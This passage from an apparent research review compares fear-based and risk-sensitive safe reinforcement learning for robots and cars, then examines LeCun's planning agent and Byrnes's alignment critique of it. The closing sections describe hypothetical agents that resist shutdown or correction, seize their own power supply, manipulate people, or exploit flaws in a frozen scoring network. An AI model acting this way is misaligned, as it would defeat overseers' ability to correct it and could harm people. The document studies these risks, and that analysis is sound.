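|---|---|---|---|---|---|
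| SAGE | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| HG-DAgger | 20 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 70 |
| Multi-Hug RL | 20 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 67 |
| TEB | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 58 |
| SAC | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 47 |

HG-DAgger and Multi-Hug RL both learn from an expert's interventions but have no fear signal, and TEB is a conventional route planner. HG-DAgger succeeded in 23 more runs than SAC, and SAGE in 33 more, so expert guidance alone can apparently produce most of the gain. The remaining ten successes could come from fear, or from SAGE's combination of imitation with reinforcement learning and a world model. SAGE averaged 0.42 metres per second over the four courses, against 0.40 for HG-DAgger and 0.44 for SAC, so slowness does not explain its perfect record. But the researchers had matched their simulator to the robot and its obstacles, so the result is weak evidence for how SAGE would perform in an unfamiliar building,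 and weaker still for a car on a road.

The expert's responses in these tests also bear on whether a car should slow down when its fear signal is high. When the obstacle crossed the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly. After repeated fine-tuning, the robot instead learned to steer behind the obstacle without stopping. In four illustrated Waymo cases, the expert changed lanes or moved to the side, and braked only in some of them. A fear signal that directly triggered the brakes would have prevented these manoeuvres. In SAGE, the fear signal determines who drives, and the driver chooses the action.

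That arrangement depends on fear rising in time. In another simulated test, a parked truck hid a pedestrian who then stepped out in front of the car. A learner with neither a fear signal nor an expert was still hitting the pedestrian after extended training. SAGE, whose expert in this test had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, drove slowly at first and sped up as it became more competent. The world model can predict a hidden pedestrian only if it has learned from experience what a parked truck may hide, so the warning is likely to be weakest on the first encounter. SAGE's designers acknowledge that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual, and that the expert may then take over late or needlessly. Handovers also matter most in these situations. Most of the simulated experts were programs that could respond at once, but a person who has stopped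 watching the road would need an earlier warning.

### Brain-SAD's emergency mode

Rong and colleagues do without an expert by giving the car two policies, one for ordinary driving and one for emergencies. Their fear formula is the same weighted sum of collision risk and uncertainty as SAGE's, averaged over several imagined futures. Their uncertainty term has the same weakness as SAGE's because it also averages each network's predicted spread.

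Fear feeds two running totals, which Rong and colleagues name after the neurotransmitters norepinephrine (N, for nervousness) and serotonin (S, for calmness):

new N = η_N × old N + k_N × F

new S = η_S × old S + k_S × (1 − F)

g = sigmoid(w_S × S − w_N × N + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ordinary policy controls the car when g is above 0.5, and the emergency policy takes over when g is below 0.5. The car learns the rates η and k from experience.

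For example, let both η be 0.8, both k be 0.2, and both totals start at 0.5, with equal weights and no bias b. If fear is 0.9 for three steps, the car enters emergency mode on the first step. If fear then drops to 0.3, the car stays in emergency mode for three more steps and returns to the ordinary policy on the fourth. This memory is short, since a step lasts about a tenth of a second, but it leads to different behaviour at the same level of fear, as SAGE's threshold does.

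The ordinary policy samples several possible actions and reweights them by multiplying each action's probability by exp((Q − λ × Ψ) / T). Q is expected reward, T controls how strongly the scores affect the weights, and Ψ combines fear with a learned estimate of long-run harm. Suppose two actions start out equally likely. Squeezing through a gap has a Q of 2 and a Ψ of 0.8, while waiting has a Q of 1.5 and a Ψ of 0.1. With λ at 1 and T at 0.5, the reweighted probability of squeezing through is 40 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without Ψ. The car then trains its policy on these new weights.

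The emergency policy works more directly. It picks out nearby vehicles that are on course to hit the car soon, and calculates the braking that each one requires:

required braking = v² / (2 × (d − d_min))

Here v is the closing speed, d is the distance and d_min is the smallest acceptable gap. If a vehicle is 25 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, and the minimum gap is 5 metres, the required deceleration is 2.5 metres per second squared. The largest required deceleration sets what Rong and colleagues call the dynamic fear boundary, and the car takes the permitted action closest to the one it had proposed.

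### Does the brain vocabulary add anything?

The braking formula is basic physics and doesn't include the fear signal F, so the "fear boundary" would be the same in a car that didn't compute F. F does help determine when the emergency policy drives.

The two neurotransmitters are also simpler than their names suggest. Both are running totals based on the same number, because nervousness adds up F and calmness adds up 1 − F. Part of the training pushes N towards 1.5F, up to a maximum of 1, and S towards 1 − 1.5F, down to a minimum of 0, so the two targets always add up to 1. If the car learned these targets exactly, the pair would reduce to a single smoothed fear signal with a threshold. If the learned rates differ, nervousness and calmness can track fear over different lengths of time, which is a real addition but doesn't depend on modelling serotonin.

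The biology may still have been a useful source of ideas. Rong and colleagues based the division between ordinary and emergency control on separate action pathways in the brain, and a fast route for emergencies is sensible. N is also more like an affect signal than most quantities with emotional names, because it combines collision risk with uncertainty, persists after its trigger ends and changes which policy controls the vehicle. But nobody compared it with a switch that uses only the current value of F, so there is no evidence that the persistence helps.

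### What the ablations show

Unlike SAGE's designers, Rong and colleagues ran *ablations*, removing parts of the system and measuring the effect. They tested the car in a traffic simulator at two junctions without traffic lights. At junction A the car turned left, and at junction B it drove straight across while another vehicle suddenly turned in from the side. Each percentage is the share of 450 episodes that ended without a collision, and the times are how long the task took. The episodes come from training, so they include early mistakes.

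| Version | A, no collision | A, time (s) | B, no collision | B, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.7% | 28.5 | 97.6% | 22.3 |
| Both policies, no imagined futures | 95.3% | 29.4 | 96.0% | 28.6 |
| Ordinary policy only | 97.8% | 30.0 | 97.3% | 29.8 |
| Ordinary policy only, no fear cost | 96.7% | 31.6 | 93.6% | 29.8 |
| Emergency policy only | 95.3% | 29.5 | 93.3% | 23.3 |
| Emergency policy only, no braking requirement | 93.1% | 29.6 | 92.0% | 24.2 |
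| Emergency policy only, no boundary at all | 86.7% | 30.6 | 82.0% | 26.4 |

Without the imagined futures there is no fear signal, and the choice between the two policies becomes more or less random. Compared with this version, the full system had 15 fewer collisions at junction A and seven fewer at junction B, out of 450 each. It also finished 6.3 seconds sooner at B. The fear-based switch therefore seems to help, though at B, the harder junction, it helped speed more than safety. The ordinary policy alone had only one more collision there than the full system, but took a third longer.

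The fear cost made more difference to safety at B, where the ordinary policy had 17 more collisions without it. However, removing it took away both the fear signal and the learned estimate of long-run harm, leaving only the reward. The ablation shows that having some safety cost is useful, but it can't show that a fear-based cost is better than an ordinary one.

The boundary on emergency actions has the largest effect, but most of that effect comes from its fixed limits on steering and acceleration, which are the same however dangerous the situation is. Removing the braking requirement lowered performance at B by 1.3 percentage points, and removing the fixed limits as well lowered it by another 10.

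### A fast driver with steady habits

Brain-SAD drove quickly despite its fear signal. At a busier junction, C, it avoided collisions in 97.1 per cent of episodes and took 28.1 seconds, compared with 93.5 per cent and 30.9 seconds for FNI-RL. SafeAuto, a driving system built on a language model that also handles images, avoided collisions in 96.7 per cent and took 31.6 seconds. Rong and colleagues describe Brain-SAD as "somewhat aggressive on speeding". At junction B, its median time to collision, the time until impact if nobody changes course, was 1.00 second, against 1.65 for SafeAuto. It also kept to the speed limit less often, 88.9 per cent of the time against 91.0. Collision counts leave out these narrow margins, which would matter more with human drivers because their reactions vary more than those of simulated traffic.

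Rong and colleagues also claim that Brain-SAD's choices are more stable when conditions change. They tested this on a series of six junctions where traffic grew heavier and then lighter.

| Method | No collision | Time (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-SAD | 94.0 ± 0.7% | 99.9 ± 0.7 | 97.4 ± 0.2 |
| FNI-RL | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 120.9 ± 17.6 | 91.1 ± 4.1 |
| SVPG | 88.9 ± 2.3% | 157.0 ± 1.7 | 89.5 ± 0.5 |
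| EFT-RL | 80.4 ± 11.2% | 238.7 ± 21.7 | 86.4 ± 2.9 |

The plots of steering and acceleration show Brain-SAD making mostly gentle adjustments while the other methods swing widely. But each plot covers only the best episode from that method's best round of training, so the plots are weak evidence of how the methods usually behave.

The variation between rounds is better evidence of predictability. Brain-SAD's completion time hardly varied, whereas FNI-RL's varied by 17.6 seconds. Fear is unlikely to explain this difference, because both systems have a fear signal. SVPG, a brain-inspired learner without one, was also consistent, although slow. Each method also had only three rounds, well short of the ten that Tomilin and colleagues settled on for a trustworthy comparison.

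## Can ordinary risk-sensitive learning do the same without a fear signal?

SAGE and Brain-SAD use a fear signal where a conventional safe learner would use a cost signal. Several families of methods that aren't described in emotional terms already make agents avoid bad outcomes. If those methods produce the same caution, a designer has little reason to build a fear signal.

### One gamble, six rules

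Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.05. Option B always gives a reward of 4. An ordinary reinforcement learner compares average rewards. A's average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the learner chooses A despite a one in twenty chance of losing 100.

The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of the variance, which measures how widely the outcomes spread. A's variance is about 575, so a weight of 0.001 lowers its score to 3.9, and the agent takes B. However, variance includes unusually good outcomes as well as unusually bad ones. An option that usually pays 4 but pays 104 one time in twenty is never worse than B, yet with a weight of 0.02 it scores −0.5 and the agent rejects it.

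Exponential utility treats losses and gains differently. It gives each outcome x the utility −exp(−θx), so a large loss weighs far more than an equal gain, and θ sets how much more. The score of a gamble is the certain payment with the same average utility:

score = −(1/θ) × ln(average of exp(−θx))

For A, the score is 4.2 when θ is 0.001 and 0.45 when θ is 0.01, so a mildly risk-averse agent still takes A.

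Worst-case learning scores each action only by its worst possible outcome. It gives A a score of −100, and would do so even if the chance of disaster were one in a million.

CVaR lies between the average and the worst case. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define it as

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q_β(X) dβ

Here X is the return, α is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over, and q_β is the β-quantile, the value that X falls below with probability β. Half of the worst tenth of A's outcomes are disasters (−100) and half are ordinary wins (10), so its CVaR is (0.05 × −100 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10 = −45. B's CVaR is still 4.

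A fear model like the one Lipton and colleagues used would subtract a penalty proportional to the predicted chance of disaster. With a penalty of 20 × 0.05 = 1, A scores 3.5, and the agent again takes B.

All the rules except the plain average agree on this gamble, but they disagree when A's usual prize rises from 10 to 30. The table gives A's score and the resulting choice.

| Rule | A usually pays 10 | A usually pays 30 |
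|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.5 (takes A) | 23.5 (takes A) |
| Average minus 0.001 × variance | 3.9 (takes B) | 22.7 (takes A) |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.01 | 0.45 (takes B) | 17.5 (takes A) |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −45 (takes B) | −35 (takes B) |
| Worst case | −100 (takes B) | −100 (takes B) |
| Average minus 20 × chance of disaster | 3.5 (takes B) | 22.5 (takes A) |

These rules all require more information about the return than its average, so distributional learners estimate many of its quantiles. With 20 quantiles, A would have 19 at 10 and one at −100. These estimates don't make the agent cautious by themselves, because they still average 4.5, but the designer can choose a rule that uses them to make it cautious.

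### Training within a budget

Constraint-based training measures harm separately from reward and adjusts the penalty weight on harm, λ, to keep it within a set limit. Bista explains that such an agent usually learns two value estimates, one for future reward and one for future harm. According to *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies the idea to robots, a high-reward behaviour can stay attractive under a fixed weight even though it exceeds the limit.

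In the gamble, A's average is 0.5 higher than B's and its chance of disaster is 0.05, so the two options tie when λ is 10. The agent always takes A below that value and always takes B above it. If a constraint allows disaster in at most 1 per cent of cases, the best policy is to take A at random one time in five, for an average of 4.1. A constraint can therefore make an agent less predictable without any emotion, because an observer can't know in advance when the agent will take A.

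### Is fear just risk aversion renamed?

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* presents a driving system, GTR2L, whose "potential risk" is the same weighted sum that *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* later calls fear. Dong Hu is the first author of both papers. Both systems maximise reward while keeping the average of this quantity under a limit, and both use the same formula for the crash penalty.

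The earlier version, GTR2L, arguably had the better warning signal because its definition of uncertainty includes disagreement between the networks, which SAGE's fear signal leaves out. However, GTR2L's formula for predictions several steps ahead also omits this disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also groups a fear model based on the amygdala with methods that aren't described as emotional, listing them all under constrained policy optimisation.

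But the claim is too strong to apply generally. An agent that takes B may be following any of five rules in the table, so a shared choice of B is poor evidence that two agents use the same mechanism. The better test is to change the situation and see which agents change their behaviour.

Mahajan and colleagues' main argument for a separate fear memory is that reward cannot erase it. In the gamble, the fear penalty fails this test and CVaR does better. The agent with the fear penalty stops choosing B when the prize is raised to 30, whereas CVaR over the worst tenth favours B until the prize exceeds 108. CVaR over the worst twentieth is −100 however large the prize is. In a longer task, CVaR loses some of this advantage because it usually applies to the total return. A robot that suffers an injury of −100 and then earns 200 finishes with 100, which may keep that run out of the worst tenth.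 A constrained learner avoids this problem because reward never enters its estimate of cost. It therefore already has the separate memory, and its budget restricts it more firmly than a fear weight, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

Pavlovian fear also ignores what an action would achieve, which risk aversion does not. Suppose B becomes a certain loss of 100. CVaR now favours the gamble, A, because its value of −45 is better than −100. A strong enough urge to withdraw from the sight of A would still keep the agent at B. Rong and colleagues criticise FNI-RL on related grounds, arguing that its fear depends only on the current state and so cannot reflect how different actions would change the danger. A Pavlovian reflex could be useful when there is no time to plan, but otherwise it is hard to see why a designer would want one.

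If A becomes harmless, an agent using CVaR favours A as soon as it learns this. But an agent that always takes B never learns that A has changed, whichever rule it follows, so long-lasting avoidance doesn't show that an agent has a fear signal. A fear signal differs only if it persists after the agent has evidence that A is safe. A fear model that keeps training on old catastrophes does this to some degree, which is useful where a danger comes and goes.

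### Caution on unfamiliar ground

The one distinctive thing a fear signal might still add is a response to unfamiliarity. An ordinary CVaR agent responds to its estimated probabilities, which may be based on almost no data.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) simulates a car crossing a map of 8,126 free cells. The direct route takes 91 steps but passes through 12 hazardous cells, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of a crash, so the car crashes on about 13.5 per cent of trips. The shortest safe detour takes 136 steps. With a reward of 300 for arriving and penalties of 40 for crashing and 1 for each step, the direct route has the higher average return despite the crash risk, 169.4 against 164.

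An agent that maximised the average always took the shortcut. A risk-averse agent that relied on its best single estimate of each probability also drove into the hazard when it had few observations of it. An agent that has crossed eight such cells has about a nine in ten chance of having seen no crash. It would then estimate the risk as zero, so its risk aversion would have no effect.

The third agent used a *credal set*, which is the whole range of probabilities that its data allow, and applied the risk-averse rule to the least favourable probability in that range. It took the detour from the first observation and never crashed. It gave up 3 per cent of the average return to remove a 13.5 per cent risk of crashing, which is clear caution without a fear signal.

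However, the experimenters gave the agent 10,000 observations of every safe cell, which kept the worst plausible chance of a crash on the detour to 2.5 per cent. With much less experience, the detour would have looked dangerous too. An agent that treats whatever it hasn't seen as dangerous can end up rejecting every route, just as an over-fearful one can.

### Blindness to success

Risk-sensitive learners also have failures, and some resemble anxiety. The most basic arises because a common CVaR method updates the agent's policy using only the worst fraction, α, of its attempts at a task. Luo and Delage's agents made 20 attempts per update in a maze, so with α at 0.1, a plain CVaR learner uses two and discards 18.

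Each step in the maze gave a reward of −1, reaching the goal gave 10, and an attempt ended after 100 steps. One square on the shortest path gave a random reward with the same average as any other step but a far larger spread, so a risk-averse agent should take a longer path to avoid it. Suppose the two worst of 20 attempts both run out of time at −100. The update depends on how far each of them falls below the cut-off for the worst tenth, which is also −100, so the update is zero. The agent learns nothing from the other 18 attempts, even if they reached the goal.

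*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) named this problem "blindness to success" and proved that, under certain conditions, the chance of escaping it falls exponentially as the flat stretch of bad outcomes extends further beyond the worst fraction α. In Luo and Delage's maze, the plain CVaR learner never found a reasonable policy. Their method, which adds a second learning signal that uses all the attempts, quickly settled on the safe route. In a lunar landing task where one half of the ground gave erratic rewards, it was the only method that learned to land on the other half almost every time.

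Another remedy resembles Brain-SAD but does not draw on neuroscience. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, because an agent often needs to be careful only in a few places. Luo and Delage found that this method improved only slightly on plain CVaR in the lunar landing task.

Rarer disasters are harder to guard against. If the chance of losing 100 in the gamble falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, disasters make up only a hundredth of the worst tenth of outcomes. A's CVaR rises to 8.9, and the agent takes A. The designer has to make α much smaller to guard against an event that rare, and a plain CVaR learner then learns from perhaps one attempt in a thousand. The fear model's danger buffer is a practical advantage here, although a designer could add the same buffer to a learner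 of costs.

### Plans that change when the agent reassesses its risk

CVaR can also make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose one run in ten begins with an accident with a reward of −200, and only these runs go on to offer the choice between A and B. Every other run ends at zero. The worst tenth of runs are then the ones with the accident, so a plan made at the start should maximise their average. That average is −195.5 with A and −196 with B, so the plan is to take A. But when the accident happens and the agent recalculates CVaR over the remaining rewards, A scores −45 and B scores 4, so it takes B.

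After a heavy loss, an agent that sticks to its original plan no longer avoids further risk. Fear has the opposite effect. In Shiv and colleagues' investment game, healthy people became much less willing to bet after losing. The agent is also harder to predict because, as Luo and Delage note, the best CVaR policy generally depends on the rewards collected so far. An observer who sees only the present situation cannot predict the agent's choice, though a running total of rewards is easy to display.

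One way to avoid the reversal is to apply CVaR separately at each step. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) includes such planners in its comparisons. However, the pessimism can compound across steps. An agent that assumes the worst tenth of outcomes at each of five independent steps plans for a combination that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

### How much return does safety cost?

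The same paper's own planners apply CVaR to the immediate cost of each action, for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. In a pushing task, they reduced collisions with obstacles by roughly 40 per cent but reached the goal much less often, because the route to it led past the obstacles. The paper fairly attributes this to the user's choice of α, but that means the user has to choose α well. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports a smoother trade-off. As risk aversion rose, a simulated agent took a longer route and entered fewer craters. Its learned behaviour was more variable when α was between 0.5 and 0.6.

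Constrained learners have more trouble when the budget is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a budget of 25 units of cost makes no sense if one unit means a catastrophe. They set the budget to zero for ten existing methods and compared them with their own. The table shows five of the eleven methods on Point Goal, where a robot has to reach targets among many hazards. The figures are averages over five training runs.

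| Method | Reward | Cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

TRPO-Lagrangian did about as much harm as SB-TRPO but earned almost none of its reward. CPO was safer than either, but its reward was negative. Both TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were inhibited, yet CPO still broke the rules in about one episode in seven. The results depend heavily on the task. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, CPO and SB-TRPO both got through nearly every episode without a violation and earned similar rewards.

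Wagner and colleagues attribute the poor results on the harder tasks to how each method learns. The two Lagrangian methods rely on an adjustable multiplier, λ. Cost can never fall below zero, so with a budget of zero, λ can rise but never fall, and the outcome depends heavily on its starting value. Raising the budget to 15 didn't solve the problem. On the easier tasks, the existing methods became much less safe for little extra reward.

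CPO's failure looks like a phobia. In a simple example, a room has two buttons, one that gives reward and one that does harm, and an untrained agent presses both. Whenever CPO is over its harm limit, it ignores reward and makes the change that reduces harm fastest, which here is to enter the room less often. Wagner and colleagues prove that its probability of entering can never rise afterwards. If it started by entering half the time, it can get at most half of the available reward, although pressing only the good button would be safe. SB-TRPO requires only a fraction of the fastest possible reduction in harm at each update, 75 per cent in these tests, so the agent can still learn about the buttons.

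An agent can also be timid because it misjudges what is harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* suggests that RLSF, the method that lost three quarters of its reward on the Goal task, had learned to overestimate costs.

Some risk-sensitive agents avoid harm completely. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), one such agent reached its goal more often than two constrained agents did in a grid world and a car task, and its chance of entering an unsafe state was zero. Both tasks included an emergency action that always keeps the agent among safe states, which a car about to skid on ice may not have.

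### The wrong problem, or the wrong solution?

Mahajan and colleagues accept that a CVaR agent could make similarly safe choices, but think it would do so for a different reason. They borrow a distinction from psychiatry between people who solve the wrong problem correctly and people who solve the right problem wrongly. They argue that a CVaR agent solves the wrong problem correctly, because it maximises only the lower tail of the outcomes. An agent with a Pavlovian bias, in their view, solves the right problem wrongly, because it still tries to maximise its total reward but sometimes withdraws when it should advance.

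The right problem to solve depends on what the numbers stand for. If losing 100 means a dented bumper, A's average of 4.5 may well be the thing to maximise, and an agent that turns down any prize to avoid the dent has the wrong goal. But maximising the average is the wrong goal if losing 100 means a dead pedestrian. Mahajan and colleagues begin their paper by pointing out that some damage is too great for later gains to make up for, which is hard to reconcile with treating total reward as the right thing to maximise.

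Their distinction is more persuasive for an agent that is still learning. Early estimates are unreliable, so a bias towards withdrawal can compensate for the agent's ignorance and then fade, whereas a CVaR agent stays risk-averse however much it learns. But if fear stands in for knowledge of one's own ignorance, a designer can represent that ignorance directly, as the credal agent shows.

It is also possible to keep the ordinary goal and use CVaR only as a limit. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) does this:

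maximise average return subject to CVaR_β(v) ≤ c

Here v is a quantity such as the robot's speed, c is its limit, and the relevant tail is the high one. An agent trained this way maximises average reward and considers the tail only to stay within the limit, so the objection about solving the wrong problem no longer applies.

Mahajan and colleagues add that CVaR may not explain the pattern in people's reaction times, which would matter to a psychologist but has no bearing on whether a robot is safe.

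### Has anyone compared them directly?

No published experiment appears to compare a fear-based agent with a well-tuned CVaR agent. Mahajan and colleagues did not simulate one, and the tests of SAGE did not include one.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* provides the nearest comparison, testing FNI-RL against SAC-Lag and SMBPO. SAC-Lag is a constrained learner with an adjustable λ, and SMBPO uses a world model to predict and penalise unsafe outcomes. The table gives the results after training on two simulated routes, one with two busy traffic-light junctions and the other long and varied.

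| Method | Junctions, success | Junctions, collisions | Long route, success | Long route, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 79% | 21% | 81% | 17% |
| SMBPO | 82% | 16% | 79% | 19% |
| FNI-RL (fear) | 90% | 9% | 88% | 12% |
| GTR2L ("potential risk") | 96% | 3% | 95% | 5% |

FNI-RL clearly beat the two conventional methods here. But at simpler junctions without traffic lights, SAC-Lag had a higher success rate than FNI-RL during training in three of four conditions (99 per cent against 96 when driving straight across in lighter traffic, for example). FNI-RL also drove relatively slowly in two other tests involving emergencies, so it may have been safer partly because it was slower.

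These results don't isolate the effect of fear, because FNI-RL also has a world model and an adversary to practise against, which SAC-Lag lacks. FNI-RL is also a constrained learner, so the comparison is between two kinds of constraint. The best system in the table has no signal named fear, but its "potential risk" would count as fear under SAGE's usage.

An ablation of GTR2L suggests that prediction quality matters more than whether a method is labelled fear-based or risk-sensitive. Removing GTR2L's reasoning about other drivers and its adjustable planning horizon raised its collision rate late in training on the long route from 6 to about 13.5 per cent, close to FNI-RL's rate of 14 per cent during training on that route.

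## Can a built-in discomfort signal keep a planning agent safe?

The most ambitious proposal for an affect-like signal also relies on good prediction. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made it while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and picks the actions it expects to cause it the least "discomfort". The work is a position paper and includes no experiments.

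Discomfort is a single number, the sum of two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The *intrinsic cost*, IC, scores how bad state s is right now. Pleasant states have a low or negative cost. Engineers write IC in advance, and learning cannot alter it. For a robot, it might cover excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery. LeCun would also include curiosity and a dislike of human pain.

The *trainable critic*, TC, predicts the intrinsic cost to come. The agent stores each state with its intrinsic cost. To train the critic, it looks up an old state and the cost recorded δ steps later, then adjusts the critic to reduce

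error = (IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ))²

If touching a stove has an intrinsic cost of 10, and the robot usually touches it just after reaching across it, the critic learns to score the reach itself at close to 10. LeCun compares pain and hunger to the intrinsic cost, and fear to the critic's anticipation of that cost. He lists "instinctive fears" among the fixed terms, but most fear in this design would be learned.

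### One planning step

Suppose a robot has to carry a kitchen knife to a drawer across the room, and a person is standing in the way. The perception module turns the camera image into a compact description of the state. The actor module proposes a sequence of actions, such as three moves straight ahead, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The cost module assigns each predicted state a penalty and adds up the penalties. If each move adds 1, and carrying the knife within reach of a person adds 5 more, a three-move route with one such state has a total penalty of 8.

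The actor revises the plan to lower the total cost and finds a five-move detour with a total cost of 5. The robot makes only the first move, stores the states and costs for training the critic, and starts again with a new image.

The robot takes the detour without anyone having programmed it, and without having to injure someone to learn it. However, if the world model wrongly predicts that the person will step aside, even a correct cost function gives the direct route a score of only 3, and the robot takes it.

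LeCun suggests that an agent facing several possible futures could minimise a combination of the average and variance of the cost, which is the simplest of the risk-averse rules in the previous section. If the person steps aside nine times in ten, the direct route has an average cost of 3.5 and a variance of 2.25. The robot then takes the detour if the weight on variance is above two thirds.

The agent also has a faster mode for skills it has practised. It trains a policy to imitate its planned actions, and the policy then chooses an action directly from the perceived state. This mode doesn't use the world model or the cost to choose actions, so the guardrail protects people only as well as the policy has learned to reproduce its effect on the planned actions.

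### What does a fixed cost protect?

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". An immutable cost has an advantage over learned fear penalties, which can fade or attach to the wrong things. He has made stronger claims in public. His 2024 slides call for systems that are controllable and safe by design instead of by fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports a post in which LeCun responds to Hinton. He would hardwire empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes the same post, where he says that such systems could act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to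 guardrails.

The equations of 2022 promise less than that. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum:

IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

Learning cannot change the terms, but another module, the configurator, sets their weights u for each task. If it lowers the weight on the knife term to a tenth, the penalty falls from 5 to 0.5, and the direct route scores best, at 3.5. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He suggests adjusting only the weights, but setting a weight to zero still switches a guardrail off. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to set subgoals.

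Engineers can't simply remove the configurator because it is the only means by which people could change the agent's motivations, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. An obvious precaution would be to set a fixed minimum for the weights on guardrails.

Even then, a large enough benefit could outweigh the guardrail, just as it could outweigh the Pavlovian fear memory. If each move with the knife carries a penalty of 4 because the task is urgent, the direct route totals 17 and the detour 20, so the agent would take the direct route. The phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests a constrained decision problem, in which the agent would reject the direct route however urgent the task was. That would be a sounder design than adding the penalties together, as the paper does.

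### Byrnes's objection

All of this assumes that engineers can write a term that recognises harm. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write one for a very capable agent.

He starts with the drives that are easy to program. An agent that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might decline to recharge it, has a reason to charm them into doing so or, better, to get control of its own power supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons, since people might cause the pain or leave the curiosity unsatisfied. Removing these drives wouldn't help much, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Treating the agent well isn't enough either,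 because a person without intrinsic kindness may cooperate while it benefits them and then stop.

The agent therefore needs a drive towards kindness, which LeCun's paper covers in a few phrases about empathy and company. In Byrnes's attempt to fill in the details, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for whether humans nearby are happy, in pain, or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. But an agent could then score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thank it. Byrnes admits that the agent wouldn't necessarily do this, but says the design gives no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

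The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any in its training data, and the critic has to do the same for plans. Random errors might be tolerable, but the planner searches for low scores, so it favours plans whose scores are wrongly low. If 1,000 plans should each score 5 and the critic gives one of them a 2, the planner picks that one. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts making its own, and finds that certain odd textures get a far more favourable score from the frozen network than any real person could. People might then want to switch the film off, which would give the agent a reason to stop them.

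In that example the agent leaves its cost function alone and manipulates the function's inputs. A planner that scores predicted states with its present cost function has little reason to rewrite it, because a future in which people get hurt still scores badly now, even if the altered module would later output zero. It would, however, have a reason to stop engineers from correcting the module. The critic is less safe, because it learns from whatever values the module has recorded. If a fault once made the module output zero during an accident, the critic would learn that the events leading up to the fault were desirable, and the planner might try to repeat them. The module's wiring and records therefore have to be immutable, as well as its code.

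One possible remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and do research, an effect this report calls inhibition.

I find the argument about kindness more convincing than the one about power because it also applies to less capable agents. Byrnes is writing about agents that can do scientific research at a human level, whereas a warehouse robot that plans ten seconds ahead can't plan to take control of the electricity supply. But the robot still has to recognise a person in an unfamiliar costume, and freezing its cost function doesn't help it do that.

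### What does the cost function see?

The first commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost would be computed from the agent's learned description of the scene, rather than from raw camera images as his example assumed. The commenter is right about the design, since LeCun's paper has the cost computed from either the state that perception produces or a future state that the world model predicts. This might make the odd textures less effective, because a good description would record "a screen showing a film" rather than "happy people".

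Byrnes replied that the scoring network might then generalise better, but that both generalisation problems would remain and labelling would become harder. People can label a video frame, but the agent's description is a long list of numbers that partly reflects how the agent is thinking about the scene. For example, someone may feel physically well but be in distress, and the right label would depend on which of these the numbers represent.

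He also asked how a fixed function could read a description whose encoding keeps changing. Suppose the knife term reads the seventh number in the description, which encodes the distance to the nearest person. After further training, that number might encode the brightness of the room instead. The function would be unchanged, but it would no longer work as a guardrail because it would be reading brightness as distance.

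Another commenter proposed slowing the world model's learning so that the cost function, and people's understanding of the agent, could keep up. The model might then change very little over any five years. I think this would work, but it gives up much of the adaptability that a learned world model is supposed to provide. Some terms in the cost function don't need this restriction because they use direct readings from a battery gauge or thermometer, which mean the same thing however much the agent learns. Unfortunately, these terms protect the robot, and there is no similar gauge for harm to a bystander.

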